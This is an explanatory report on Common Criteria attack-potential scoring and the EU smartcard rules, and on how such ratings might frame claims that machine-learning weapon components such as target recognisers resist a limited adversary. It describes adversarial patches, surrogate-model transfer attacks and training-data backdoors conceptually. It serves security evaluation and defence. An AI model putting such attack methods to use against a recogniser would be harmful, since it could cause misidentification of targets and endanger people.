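# Common Criteria attack-potential ratings as a model for claims about learned weapon components

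## What does it mean to claim that a weapon component resists a limited adversary?

The Common Criteria (CC) is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. ISO and IEC publish it as ISO/IEC 15408 and its companion methodology, the CEM, as ISO/IEC 18045. A laboratory independent of the maker looks for ways to break a product and scores each attack by the effort it would take, which the standard calls attack potential. From these scores, the laboratory judges how capable an attacker the product can resist. A buyer who cannot examine the product can then learn from its certificate what sort of attacker it should withstand.

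A weapon that contains machine learning raises a similar need. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, not from written rules. For example, a target recogniser labels the objects in a weapon's camera image as tanks, trucks or ambulances. Its developers collect labelled pictures, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model labels most of them correctly. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), testers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, argue in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* that testers currently lack procedures for judging how far to trust such a model and where it is open to attack.

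### What random tests can establish

Suppose the maker of a target recogniser tests it on 300 vehicles, in weather, light and positions drawn at random from the conditions in which the weapon has to work, and it labels every one correctly. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 correct labels is (1 − p)^300, which is about 4.9% when p = 1%. A recogniser that failed 1% of the time or more would therefore produce this record less than one time in twenty. This is what it means to say that the failure rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence.

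After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The bound requires independent trials, and 300 frames from one video of one tank are closer to one trial than to 300. It also holds only for conditions like those in the sample, so trials in a summer desert give no bound for a snowy forest. Conditions also change over time. Smith and colleagues give the example of vehicle recognition, where new models of vehicle appear and old ones change after training has ended.

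An adversary is a worse problem than drift, because he chooses the conditions. Let A be the set of things he is able to do to a scene, such as painting a vehicle or moving it. Two failure rates are then in play:

- R = the average failure rate over scenes drawn from the sampled conditions
- R(A) = the highest average failure rate that any action in A can produce over those scenes

The 300 trials put a limit on R but not on R(A), which is at least as large as R if A includes the option of doing nothing. If one natural scene in a billion happens to contain a pattern that fools the recogniser, the chance that 300 random trials include such a scene is about one in 3.3 million, so the recogniser will almost certainly pass. An adversary who knows the pattern can still paint it on every vehicle he owns.

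That example is invented, but real models behave in roughly this way. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, point to the number of possible inputs an attacker can search. A widely used image model of the time took colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which allows 2^1,204,224 different inputs, and training covers only a tiny fraction of them. Inputs that cause errors seldom turn up by chance, but an attacker can search for them efficiently. For the same reason, they describe a good test-set score as a heuristic guarantee, which gives no formal assurance that the model is correct or robust.

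### How an adversary attacks a learned component

An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern designed to cause an image model to make mistakes. Smith and colleagues show a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides the wearer from software that detects people. The equivalent for a target recogniser would be a panel on the side of a tank that causes the recogniser to label the tank a truck.

How hard it is to design such a patch depends a good deal on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, he has full knowledge of the model. For example, he might capture a weapon, read the model out of its memory, and compute how each small change in the image would shift the output. In a black-box attack, he can see only the model's outputs, or has no access to the model at all. He might capture a weapon whose memory is locked, so that he can only show it vehicles and record the labels it gives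 them.

An attacker without the model can build a substitute, called a surrogate model, and attack that first, hoping the result also works on the real target. He might train his own recogniser on public photographs of the same vehicles, design a patch that fools it, and paint that patch on his tanks. Berghoff and colleagues report that attacks often carry over in this way, even between models of different types. They call this a grey-box attack, since the attacker still needs a general idea of the design and the training data. Keeping the model secret therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

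An attacker who can alter the training data can also plant a backdoor. Berghoff and colleagues describe a traffic-sign model that classifies a stop sign correctly unless it has a yellow note stuck on it, in which case the model classifies it as a speed limit of 100. The attacker causes this by adding examples with the note to the training set. Ordinary test pictures almost never contain the note, so the model's test score barely changes, and random testing misses the backdoor for the same reason that it misses a patch.

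Berghoff and colleagues also find that physical attacks take much more effort than purely digital ones, because the attacker cannot foresee every viewing angle, the dirt on the lens, or the temperature of the sensor. Several research groups had nevertheless made physical attacks work by 2020, mainly by designing patterns that still work under rotation and movement.

### Why the claim has to name an adversary

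No amount of testing can establish that the recogniser resists all attacks. A patch of only 50 by 50 colour pixels can take 2^60,000 different forms. A tester can run 300 trials with one of them in view and obtain a valid bound, but the bound applies only to that patch.

The second kind of evidence comes from having skilled people search for a patch that works. One working attack refutes the claim, but a failed search shows only that these people found nothing with the time, knowledge and equipment they had. That is some evidence that attackers no better placed than the searchers would also fail, and much weaker evidence about anyone else.

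In principle, resistance could also be proved mathematically, though in 2020 Berghoff and colleagues thought formal verification of such models at least extremely difficult. A proof would also have to specify exactly which changes it covers. If it covers only changes to each pixel below some small size, it doesn't cover an adversary who uses paint. A proof would therefore also hold only against a limited adversary, but the limit would be on what he may change, not on how hard he may try.

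An honest claim is therefore a bounded-adversary claim, meaning that the component resists any attacker whose means stay within stated limits. For example, the claim might be that no one with commercial equipment but no access to the model can find a working patch within a month. In the notation above, the limits determine the set A, and the claim is that R(A) stays low.

A claim that a weapon component resists a limited adversary has to specify how much the adversary knows about the component. Berghoff and colleagues knew of no general defence that reliably held once the attacker understood how it worked, and they thought that in most cases the attacker should be presumed able to find out. A recogniser might therefore resist an attacker who is ignorant of its defences but fail against an otherwise identical attacker who has a copy of the design.

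A real enemy may exceed the stated limits, so the claim is useful to a buyer only if he can compare those limits with the adversary he expects. That comparison requires a common way of measuring an attacker's means.

### Where the Common Criteria comes from and who does what

The Common Criteria is the longest-running scheme that certifies claims of this form, and it grew out of defence procurement. Its American predecessor, the US Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (the "Orange Book"), tied each rating to particular technical features that a computer system had to contain. In May 1990 France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). Under ITSEC, the developer instead set out the product's security features in a document, and evaluators checked the product against it.

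The four European governments, Canada and the United States then merged these schemes with a Canadian one, largely so that a company selling to defence and intelligence customers would need only one evaluation. The result, the Common Criteria, has been in effect since 1999 and kept the European idea of a developer's own document. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) is the fifth edition of Part 1, dated May 2026. Its foreword lists revised terminology, better alignment with the companion methodology and corrections of mistakes. The edition keeps the general model of the 2022 edition.

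Part 1 of Common Criteria (2022) defines the main terms. The target of evaluation is the product, or the part of it, under evaluation. The developer writes the security target, a document that states what the product must protect and against which threats. This document lists the security requirements, the functions that an attack must not defeat. It also describes the operational environment, meaning the conditions of use, including protections outside the product. The evaluators assume these conditions hold and do not check them.

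Under the companion methodology, Common Criteria (2022), a sponsor, often the developer, supplies the evidence. An evaluation laboratory examines the security target and then the product, gives the verdicts, and justifies them in a technical report. A national certification body (the "evaluation authority" in Common Criteria) receives the report, confirms that the laboratory did the work to the required standard, and issues the certificate. In Germany this body is the Federal Office for Information Security, where Berghoff and colleagues work.

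The company that trained a target recogniser would write its security target, which might require that the recogniser never label a marked ambulance as a tank. The recogniser could be evaluated on its own, since the definitions allow a target of evaluation to be a single part of a product. But Part 1 states that unsuitable methods or inappropriate products can make evaluation results meaningless, and it does not guarantee that the standard fits every area of IT.

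### Two scales that are easy to confuse

A certificate usually shows an evaluation assurance level, or EAL, from 1 to 7. The EAL is closer to a measure of how much the evaluators examined than to a grade for security, though many people read it as one. A separate requirement, the vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN), covers the strength of the attacker and has five levels of its own. Part 5 of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), packages the two as follows.

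| EAL | What the level adds to the examination | AVA_VAN level | Attacker assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interface specification, user guidance, independent tests | 1 | Basic |
| 2 | Basic design, the developer's own test results | 2 | Basic |
| 3 | Fuller test coverage, controls on the development site | 2 | Basic |
| 4 | Modular design, part of the source code | 3 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 5 | Semi-formal design descriptions | 4 | Moderate |
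| 6 | Formal model of selected security policies | 5 | High |
| 7 | Formal design, complete repeat of the developer's tests | 5 | High |

The last column gives bands of attack potential, which evaluators calculate from points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. Attack potential rises with the assurance level, but not at every step. EAL3 involves more examination than EAL2, and EAL7 more than EAL6, but the assumed attacker is the same within each pair.

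A developer can also deliberately claim resistance to a stronger attacker without raising the EAL. The standard permits augmentation, which means adding a requirement to a package or replacing one with a stricter version, as long as the developer justifies it. A smart card maker can keep EAL4 and replace AVA_VAN.3 with AVA_VAN.5. The maker then claims that the card resists a High attacker, whereas an ordinary EAL5 claim covers only a Moderate one. The standard does not recognise an EAL with a component removed.

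For a learned component, the AVA_VAN scale is more promising than the EALs. The higher EALs depend on design documents, source code and formal models that a person can read and reason about. A target recogniser has some source code, but its behaviour comes from millions of trained parameters, and Berghoff and colleagues consider it infeasible for a human to translate these into terms that explain how the model works. According to Part 5, EAL7 is in practice limited to products with narrow security functions that lend themselves to formal analysis.

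The attacker scale depends on other parts of the Common Criteria, however, because each AVA_VAN level requires certain design evidence to direct the evaluators' search for weaknesses. AVA_VAN.3, for example, requires a description of the product's modular design. Anyone who uses the scale for a target recogniser has to find something else to direct the search, or accept that finding no weaknesses is weaker evidence of resistance.

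## How does the Common Criteria score an attack?

The laboratory assigns points to an attack for time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment, then looks up the total in a table of bands that run from Basic to Beyond High. A low total for a successful attack is bad for the product because it means people with modest means can break it. The points and bands come from Annex B of *CEM:2022*, the Common Criteria's companion methodology.

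### The five factors

Elapsed time is the total time an attacker needs to notice that a weakness may exist, develop an attack, and carry it out. The evaluator estimates it for the worst case. An attack that takes one month scores 4 points. Each of the next three months adds 3 points, and each step after that adds 2. The scale stops at six months, so all longer attacks score the same.

Expertise means general knowledge of the technology and of ways to attack it, such as how Unix systems work or how to exploit a buffer overflow. A layman has none. A proficient person knows how products of this type behave. An expert also understands the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware, and knows techniques for devising new attacks. The highest level, multiple experts, applies only when separate stages of the attack need experts in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.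 A group of proficient people still counts as proficient, however many there are.

Knowledge of the product covers what the attacker has to know about this particular design. Its levels depend on how closely the developer guards the information. Public information is available to anyone. The developer shares restricted information with other firms under non-disclosure agreements, keeps sensitive information within particular teams, and confines critical information to a few individuals. If an attack needs several kinds of information, the evaluator scores only the most closely guarded kind. A circuit diagram known to only a few individuals can score 11 points, but the same diagram scores 0 once someone has posted it online.

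Window of opportunity measures how much access to the product an attacker needs. It is related to elapsed time but separate from it, because an attacker may work for months at home and need only a few minutes with the product. It also covers the number of copies he needs, which matters when the attack tends to destroy the device. Access is unlimited if he runs no risk of detection and can easily get enough copies. It is easy if he needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies, moderate if he needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred, and difficult if he needs a month or more, or a hundred copies or more.

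The last step on this factor, "none", has no number and means that the attack cannot succeed in the product's operational environment. For example, the attack takes two weeks but the system changes its key every week, or it requires two weeks at a machine that guards check regularly. An evaluator cannot rely on patrols if the attacker can reach the product over a network, or if nobody knows where the product will be installed.

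Standard equipment is readily available to the attacker, like a downloaded tool or a protocol analyser. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire, but not undue effort. The annex's examples include tools for measuring a chip's power consumption and hundreds of PCs linked across the Internet. Equipment is bespoke if it is very expensive, if it has to be specially made, or if its supplier controls who may have it. If separate stages of an attack need clearly different sets of specialised equipment, the evaluator scores them together as bespoke.

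| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4; up to two months 7; up to three months 10; up to four months 13; up to five months 15; up to six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: attack not possible |
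| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Evaluators may choose values between the steps. For example, an attack that needs twenty copies of the product can score from 1 to 4 for opportunity, and knowledge of a design that the developer adapted from a published one can score from 0 to 3.

### From points to a verdict

The total places the attack in a band, and the band determines which levels of the vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) the product can still meet.

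| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels the product fails | Levels it can still meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 to 5 | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.5 | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None | All |

The highest possible total is 57, so an attack can reach the top band with less than half of that. No single factor is enough to reach High. A layman with no inside information who needs more than six months scores 19, which is still Moderate.

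The evaluator first lists attack scenarios that are possible in the operational environment, using sources that depend on the level of the evaluation. For AVA_VAN.1, the evaluator mainly searches public sources for known weaknesses. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, that search should include conference papers and university theses, and for AVA_VAN.4 and 5 the evaluator also works through all the design evidence according to a plan written in advance. At any level above AVA_VAN.1, the evaluator can consider five general types of attack: going around a protection, tampering with it, beating it directly (by guessing a password, for example), monitoring what leaks from it, and exploiting bad instructions or settings.

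The evaluator then works out on paper how each attack would work and what it would score. He can skip the calculation if it is obvious whether the attack is within the assumed attacker's reach, but he has to do it for any weakness that turns out to be exploitable. Where the analysis leaves doubt, he tries the attack on the product, though he doesn't always have to finish it. For example, if an experiment reveals part of a secret key, he has to consider how an attacker would get the rest and whether the complete attack is realistic. The score is for the complete attack, and his technical report has to give the reasons for any estimates.

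The evaluator next discards the attacks that did not defeat a security requirement and compares each remaining attack with the level the developer claimed. The product fails if any of them contradicts that claim. In the annex's example, a developer claims AVA_VAN.5 and an attack worth 21 points succeeds. An attacker with High potential can therefore break the product, which resists only attackers with Moderate potential, so the evaluation fails.

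The verdict depends only on the successful attack with the lowest total. That total must be at least 10 for the product to meet AVA_VAN.1 and 2, 14 for AVA_VAN.3, 20 for AVA_VAN.4 and 25 for AVA_VAN.5. The evaluator also has to consider combinations of weaknesses, because two that would each be hard to exploit alone may together allow an easier attack. The basic sum leaves out luck, but the evaluator can depart from the calculated rating, with justification, if an attack relies on an unlikely coincidence.

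A developer can also use these tables to decide what to claim. The developer lists the attacks that must not succeed, scores each one, and takes the highest score. If that score falls in the Moderate band, the developer needs AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

### How the factors trade off

An attacker can often replace one kind of effort with another, so the factors are not independent. Suppose an expert with a laptop and public information needs three months to break a device. That scores 10 for time and 6 for expertise, 16 in all. With specialised equipment, the same expert could do it in two weeks, which scores 2 + 6 + 4 = 12. The evaluator uses the lowest score that suffices for the attack, so the device is rated at 12 and fails AVA_VAN.3, which it would have passed at 16. An evaluator who misses the faster route will therefore rate the product too highly.

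Because the points are added together, the factors trade off at fixed rates. Needing an expert instead of a layman adds 6 points, the same as needing two months instead of one week. Needing critical information adds 11 points, slightly more than the 10 for needing three months of work. These rates apply to every attack on every product unless the evaluator adjusts the numbers.

Other people's work can also lower the score. Using equipment well normally takes expertise, but Common Criteria include an exception for when someone writes a tool that needs little skill and gives it away on the Internet. In the example above, a free program that let a layman break the device in an afternoon would lower the total from 12 to 0, with no change in the device.

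### Why motivation is not in the sum

The annex describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but the points table has no row for motivation, apparently because the word covers several things, none of which is easy to score.

Motivation may refer to how likely an attack is, but except at the extremes, it is difficult to turn an attacker's motivation into a probability. It may also refer to the value of what the product protects, but that value is subjective and depends largely on the owner. Or it may refer to how much effort an attacker is willing to make, which the other factors already cover, because a highly motivated attacker will learn the skills, buy the equipment and spend the time.

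Motivation does matter earlier, when a developer decides whether to have the product evaluated and which level to claim. If the product guards something that people badly want, the developer should expect attackers with more resources and claim a higher level. After that, the evaluator measures only effort. A total of 16 measures how hard the attack is, not how likely anyone is to attempt it.

### A worked example: guessing a pass number

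Annex B ends with a complete calculation for a network whose users log in at terminals in many different places, with no effective control over who uses a terminal or for how long. Each user chooses a pass number of four to six digits. The system rejects runs such as 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and numbers that repeat a digit.

The evaluator assumes the worst case, that the user picks only four digits. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways to choose four different digits in order. Excluding the seven rising runs (0123 to 6789) and the seven falling runs leaves 5,026 numbers.

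The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong attempt, but it resets its count of wrong attempts after five minutes. An attacker can therefore try five numbers every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without locking the terminal. On average he has to try half of the numbers, or 2,513, which takes about 42 hours.

Forty-two hours falls between a day and a week and scores 1. The attacker can be a layman with standard equipment and no knowledge of the product, all of which score 0. That leaves the window of opportunity. The annex describes the access as "easy" and arrives at a total of 1, but easy access scores 1 by itself, so the total should then be 2. The example leaves room for three readings:

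| Reading of the access | Reason | Points for access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Nothing controls who uses a terminal or for how long | 0 | 1 |
| Easy | The annex uses this word | 1 | 2 |
| Moderate | Easy covers less than a day, and the attack takes 42 hours | 4 | 5 |

The verdict is the same in each case. Any total from 0 to 9 falls in the Basic band, and the product fails at every AVA_VAN level. (The annex calls a score of 1 too low even for Basic, although its own table starts that band at 0. This makes no difference either, since no level tolerates such an attack.)

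The choice of reading would matter for a somewhat stronger system. If the system required six digits, there would be 151,190 possible numbers, and the average search would take about 52 days, which scores 7. Rating access as unlimited adds nothing, so the total is 7 and the product still fails every level. But an evaluator who rates access as difficult, because the attacker needs it for over a month, adds 10 and gets 17, so the product meets AVA_VAN.3. Unlimited is the better rating here, because it means the attacker runs no risk of detection, and nobody watches these terminals. Still, an evaluator who applied the time limits literally could rate access as difficult.

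### Where the numbers come from and which edition applies

The values in both tables are conventions, which the Common Criteria describe as "not mathematically proven". The annex calls the points table a guide, says the numbers may need adjusting for a particular technology or environment, and refers evaluators to their national certification body for advice. That body can also require a different method. The annex has no data on whether two laboratories would give the same attack the same score.

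The numbers above come from the 2022 edition, which has since had corrections. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board (CCMB) collects them in *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), and evaluators must apply the latest version, according to the Common Criteria's *Publications* page. None of the 25 entries on the methodology in version 1.2, dated 15 October 2025, changes the scoring. The only one about vulnerability analysis corrects a cross-reference so that evaluators consult the right set of test documents.

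ISO/IEC's version of the methodology had the same content as CEM:2022 until May 2026, when a new edition replaced it. The new edition's foreword lists three main changes: alignment with the new edition of the standard, updated terminology, and a review of the tasks that evaluators carry out. Attack potential is not on the list, but the list is too general to rule out a changed number. Anyone evaluating under the 2026 edition should therefore take the points from its own Annex B, which the table of contents marks as normative, meaning binding.

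### Smartcards: separate scores for finding and repeating an attack

An adjustment can go as far as replacing both tables, as evaluators do for smartcards and similar devices. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes the current rules for the EU's certification scheme as *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). They derive from a document that smartcard makers, laboratories and certification bodies developed together. The European Commission adopted an earlier version of the rules in January 2024. When ENISA published the 2025 version, which mainly clarifies some rules on access to information, the Commission had not yet adopted it.

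The main change is that evaluators score each attack twice, once for identification and once for exploitation, and add the results. Identification covers creating the attack and showing that it succeeds on one card. Exploitation covers repeating it on another card, using a script from the identification phase that describes every step.

| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
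| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0 / 0; under a day 1 / 3; under a week 2 / 4; under a month 3 / 6; over a month 5 / 8; over four months 6 / 10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0 / 0; proficient 2 / 2; expert 5 / 4; multiple experts 7 / 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0 / 0; restricted 2 / 2; sensitive 4 / 3; critical 6 / 5; information that only a few people know ("critical+") 9 / not practical |
| Access to the product | Under 10 cards 0 / 0; under 30 cards 1 / 2; under 100 cards 2 / 4; over 100 cards 3 / 6 |
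| Equipment | None 0 / 0; standard 1 / 2; specialised 3 / 4; bespoke 5 / 6; multiple bespoke 7 / 8 |
| Special test cards | Public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

ENISA explains the split by saying that people who rely on the certificates need to know how much effort an attack takes to develop, and how much it takes once someone has put the script on the Internet. Under the rules, a different attacker carries out the exploitation and has everything the first one learned. This is a deliberate worst-case assumption, since rival criminal groups may not share their methods.

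Two invented attacks show why a single total is not enough. In both, an expert spends five weeks extracting a secret key, using specialised equipment, public information and a few cards he has bought. All type A cards contain the same key, but each type B card has its own, so breaking another type B card means extracting its key, which takes an expert two more weeks with the same equipment.

| | General method | Smartcards: identification | Smartcards: exploitation | Smartcard total |
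|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, shared key | 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 | 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Type B, separate keys | 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 | 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 | 6 + 4 + 4 = 14 | 27 |

The general method gives both attacks 17 points, because five weeks and seven weeks fall in the same step of the time scale. But the attack on type A would be far worse for a bank, because a single five-week effort opens every card it has issued to anyone with the key. The smartcard rules award no points for exploitation when the attacker already has a master key common to all the cards, so type A scores 13 and type B 27.

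The split also gives more weight to the effort of repeating an attack. A few weeks of work are worth 3 points in identification and 6 in exploitation. A card gets the most credit if attacking each further card takes a lot of time, many samples or expensive equipment. Secret information counts for somewhat less in exploitation than in identification, and the rules treat a script that still requires sensitive information as unusual.

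Since evaluators now add two sets of points, the thresholds are higher. Each figure below is the lowest total that a successful attack may have if the product is to meet the level:

| Level | Attacker the product must resist | General method | Smartcards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | Basic | 10 | 16 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | 14 | 21 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | 20 | 25 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | 25 | 31 |

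Type A therefore fails every level and type B meets AVA_VAN.4. Under the general method, both would have met AVA_VAN.3 and failed AVA_VAN.4.

The band names mean different things in the general method and the smartcard rules. In the general method, a band describes the attacker who can carry out the attack, so a product fails at AVA_VAN.5 if an attack rated High succeeds against it. In the smartcard rules, the band describes the attacker whom the card resists, so AVA_VAN.5 requires a rating of High, which starts at 31 points.

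The smartcard rules also replace some of the general definitions with figures. Equipment is normally standard if it costs up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that. The list of standard tools includes a high-end graphics card. Access depends only on the number of cards, because the attacker can take a card home and work on it for as long as he likes. The rules treat obtaining cards as impractical beyond a limit that depends on how many the maker produces. For 20,000 cards, the limit is 1,025 for identification and 248 for exploitation.

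Whether an attack takes too long to be useful depends on what the card protects. An attack that takes a week is useless if each card has its own key and the issuer blocks lost cards within days, but one that takes a year may still be worthwhile if the card contains a key for the whole system. When evaluators need a general limit, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly how long an issuer uses a generation of cards before replacing it.

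The last row of the points table covers special cards that developers lend to laboratories. These may have some protections switched off or a secret key that the evaluator knows, which makes weaknesses much quicker to find. A real attacker would have to steal such a card or persuade an insider to hand one over. The evaluator therefore calculates two totals, one from the estimated effort without the special card, and one from the actual effort with it plus up to 9 points for the difficulty of getting it. Normally the lower total counts. But the evaluator rates the attack as not practical if it would be impractical without the special card, the card is not in the public class, and the developer formally asserts that users of ordinary cards cannot reach the function that the special card provides.

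Scores can also change over time. When an attack is new, the time and expertise that went into inventing it count towards identification. The certification body later sets a date after which they stop counting, because the method has become common knowledge. Suppose that by then an expert who knows the method needs only a few days to make it work on a type B card. The 5 points for identification time become 2, and the total drops from 27 to 24. The card would no longer meet AVA_VAN.4, even though its design hasn't changed.

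## What does a passed vulnerability analysis claim?

When a product passes, the laboratory has found no attack that works in the assumed operational environment, defeats a security requirement, and scores below the threshold for the claimed level. This is evidence for the much stronger claim that no such attack exists, but the evidence is only as good as the laboratory's search.

### The claim and the evidence for it

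Let W be the set of all attacks that would defeat a security requirement in the assumed environment, including those nobody has thought of yet. Let F be the attacks in W that the laboratory found, and T the threshold, which is 14 points for AVA_VAN.3 under the general method.

- Claim: every attack in W scores at least T
- Evidence: every attack in F scores at least T

Since F is part of W, the easiest attack in F can't be easier than the easiest attack in W. If the scores are right, an incomplete search can therefore make a product look stronger than it is, but never weaker. If the laboratory finds no attacks, F is empty and the product passes, however superficial the search was.

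Under the Common Criteria methodology, the evaluator determines directly from penetration tests (their own attempts to break the product) whether it resists an attacker with the assumed potential. The product fails only if the tests reveal an attack within that attacker's potential, so the evaluator concludes that it is resistant if they find no such attack.

How much a clean search should reassure a buyer depends on how likely the search was to find an existing attack. As an invented example, suppose 30% of products of a certain type have an attack below the threshold. If a search finds such an attack half the time, the chance that a product with a clean result still has one is 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. If a search finds it nine times in ten, the chance is about 4%. The methodology specifies what the evaluator has to examine and how systematically, but it gives neither the share of products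 with such an attack nor the chance that a search would find one.

### How the search deepens

| Level | Evidence the evaluator searches | Method |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Public information about the product | Search for known weaknesses |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Also the interface specification, the design, and the developer's account of how the product protects itself | Unstructured analysis |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Also part of the implementation, such as source code | Focused analysis |
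| AVA_VAN.4 and 5 | All the design evidence, including the implementation | Methodical analysis |

At AVA_VAN.1, the evaluator looks only for weaknesses that are easy to identify, in sources such as mailing lists and security forums. At AVA_VAN.2, the evaluator also reads the design documents and lists weaknesses the product might have. He ranks them by how likely each is to exist, how much effort it would take to exploit, and how much control it would give an attacker, and uses the ranking to direct his tests. The analysis is unstructured in that it relies on his experience with similar products.

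In focused analysis, at AVA_VAN.3, the evaluator also pursues "areas of concern", parts of the evidence that trouble him although he knows of no attack on them. An example is an interface so complicated that its programmers probably made mistakes. He may examine a representative sample of the evidence, and his approach can change as he learns more. He also broadens the public search from the product itself to the technologies used in it.

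Methodical analysis does not allow sampling. The evaluator should agree the plan with the certification body and has to show that it covers everything the developer supplied. AVA_VAN.5 also uses methodical analysis, but the evaluator acts as an attacker with High rather than Moderate attack potential.

The evaluator need not test attacks beyond the claimed level, which a buyer might not expect. He can leave an attack out of the tests if his analysis supports the view that it would need more potential than the assumed attacker has. If he overestimates the potential required, no test will correct the error.

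The other rule excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The evaluators check that a product implements its algorithm correctly, but not whether a mathematician could break the algorithm itself, so a pass at any level is no evidence that the algorithm is secure.

### Weaknesses that a pass allows

A residual vulnerability is a known weakness that takes more attack potential to exploit than the claimed level covers. A product can pass at AVA_VAN.3, for example, with known attacks rated Moderate or above.

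A product can pass even if the laboratory has successfully attacked it. The type B smartcard in the earlier example would pass at AVA_VAN.4, although an expert had extracted its secret key. The certificate would still be accurate, because the attack took more effort than the claim covers.

The evaluator lists residual vulnerabilities in the technical report, with the source of each, the security requirement it would defeat, and its points on the five factors. The list may be incomplete. *Scheme Note 22* (2020), from Sweden's certification body for IT security, CSEC, requires only those one band above the claim. An evaluator working at AVA_VAN.2 reports Enhanced-Basic weaknesses but may omit Moderate ones. CSEC reasons that evaluators would typically not recognise the harder attacks. A short list therefore shouldn't reassure a buyer who expects a Moderate attacker.

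The evaluator also sets aside attacks that the operational environment prevents. For example, he may drop an attack that involves opening the device if only authorised users can touch it. He records the reason, but the attack does not count against the product, even if it would be easy elsewhere. If the maker of a target recogniser stated in the security target that the enemy never gets hold of the weapon, the evaluator could leave out every attack that begins with a captured weapon. A buyer could then learn little from the pass about weapons that soldiers leave behind on a battlefield.

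An assumption can also fail when the product becomes part of a larger system. For example, evaluators might dismiss some weaknesses in a component because its operating system has a certain service switched off. If that service is on in the larger system, those weaknesses matter again, so the methodology requires the evaluators of the combined product to recheck such assumptions.

Combined weaknesses can also turn a pass into a fail. Suppose an expert could extract a device's key within a month using standard equipment, but only with design information known to a few individuals. This attack scores 21 (4 for time, 6 for expertise and 11 for the design information), so the device meets AVA_VAN.4. Suppose the device also has a service port that sends the design notes to anyone who plugs in a laptop. If no security requirement protects the notes, the port is harmless by itself and gets no score.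 But an attacker who uses the port no longer needs restricted information, so the attack on the key scores only 10 and the device fails AVA_VAN.3.

An evaluator who rates weaknesses one at a time will miss attacks that combine them, and checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Twenty weaknesses form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

### How long the claim lasts

The laboratory can search only for attacks that someone could think of at the time. If 30 days pass between the vulnerability assessment and the final report, CSEC says the evaluator should search the public databases again. CSEC may also ask for an update if a new weakness turns up before it decides on the certificate. These checks do not cover attack methods invented after that decision.

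The European Union's scheme, the EUCC, provides for reassessing an unchanged product when the threats around it change, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amended the scheme's rules in December 2025. If the product does well, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If not, it withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. ENISA must also publish the security target for each certificate, so a buyer can check which environment the evaluators assumed.

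### "Substantial" and "high" in the European scheme

The EUCC also attaches a simpler label to each certificate. Under the 2024 regulation that set up the scheme, a product that meets AVA_VAN.1 or 2 has "substantial" assurance, and one that meets AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5 has "high" assurance.

The labels "substantial" and "high" come from the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The European standards body ETSI restates their definitions in *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025). Both levels are intended to minimise known cybersecurity risks. Substantial assurance is also intended to minimise the risk of attacks by people with limited skills and resources, while high assurance is intended to do the same for attacks by people with significant skills and resources.

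A product can have "high" assurance without being able to resist an attacker with High attack potential. At AVA_VAN.3, a product has the "high" label but only has to resist an Enhanced-Basic attacker. It can pass even if an expert with specialised equipment and public information could break it in a month, because that attack scores 6 + 4 + 4 = 14, which is just enough for a pass. Many people would say that such an attacker has significant skills and resources, so the AVA_VAN level is more informative than the label.

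At AVA_VAN.4 and 5, the top two levels, the Commission lists supporting documents for only two kinds of product: smartcards and similar devices, and hardware with "security boxes", such as payment terminals and the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours. A target recogniser is neither, so its maker would have no such agreed guidance for a claim at those levels.

### The alternative: a distribution of effort

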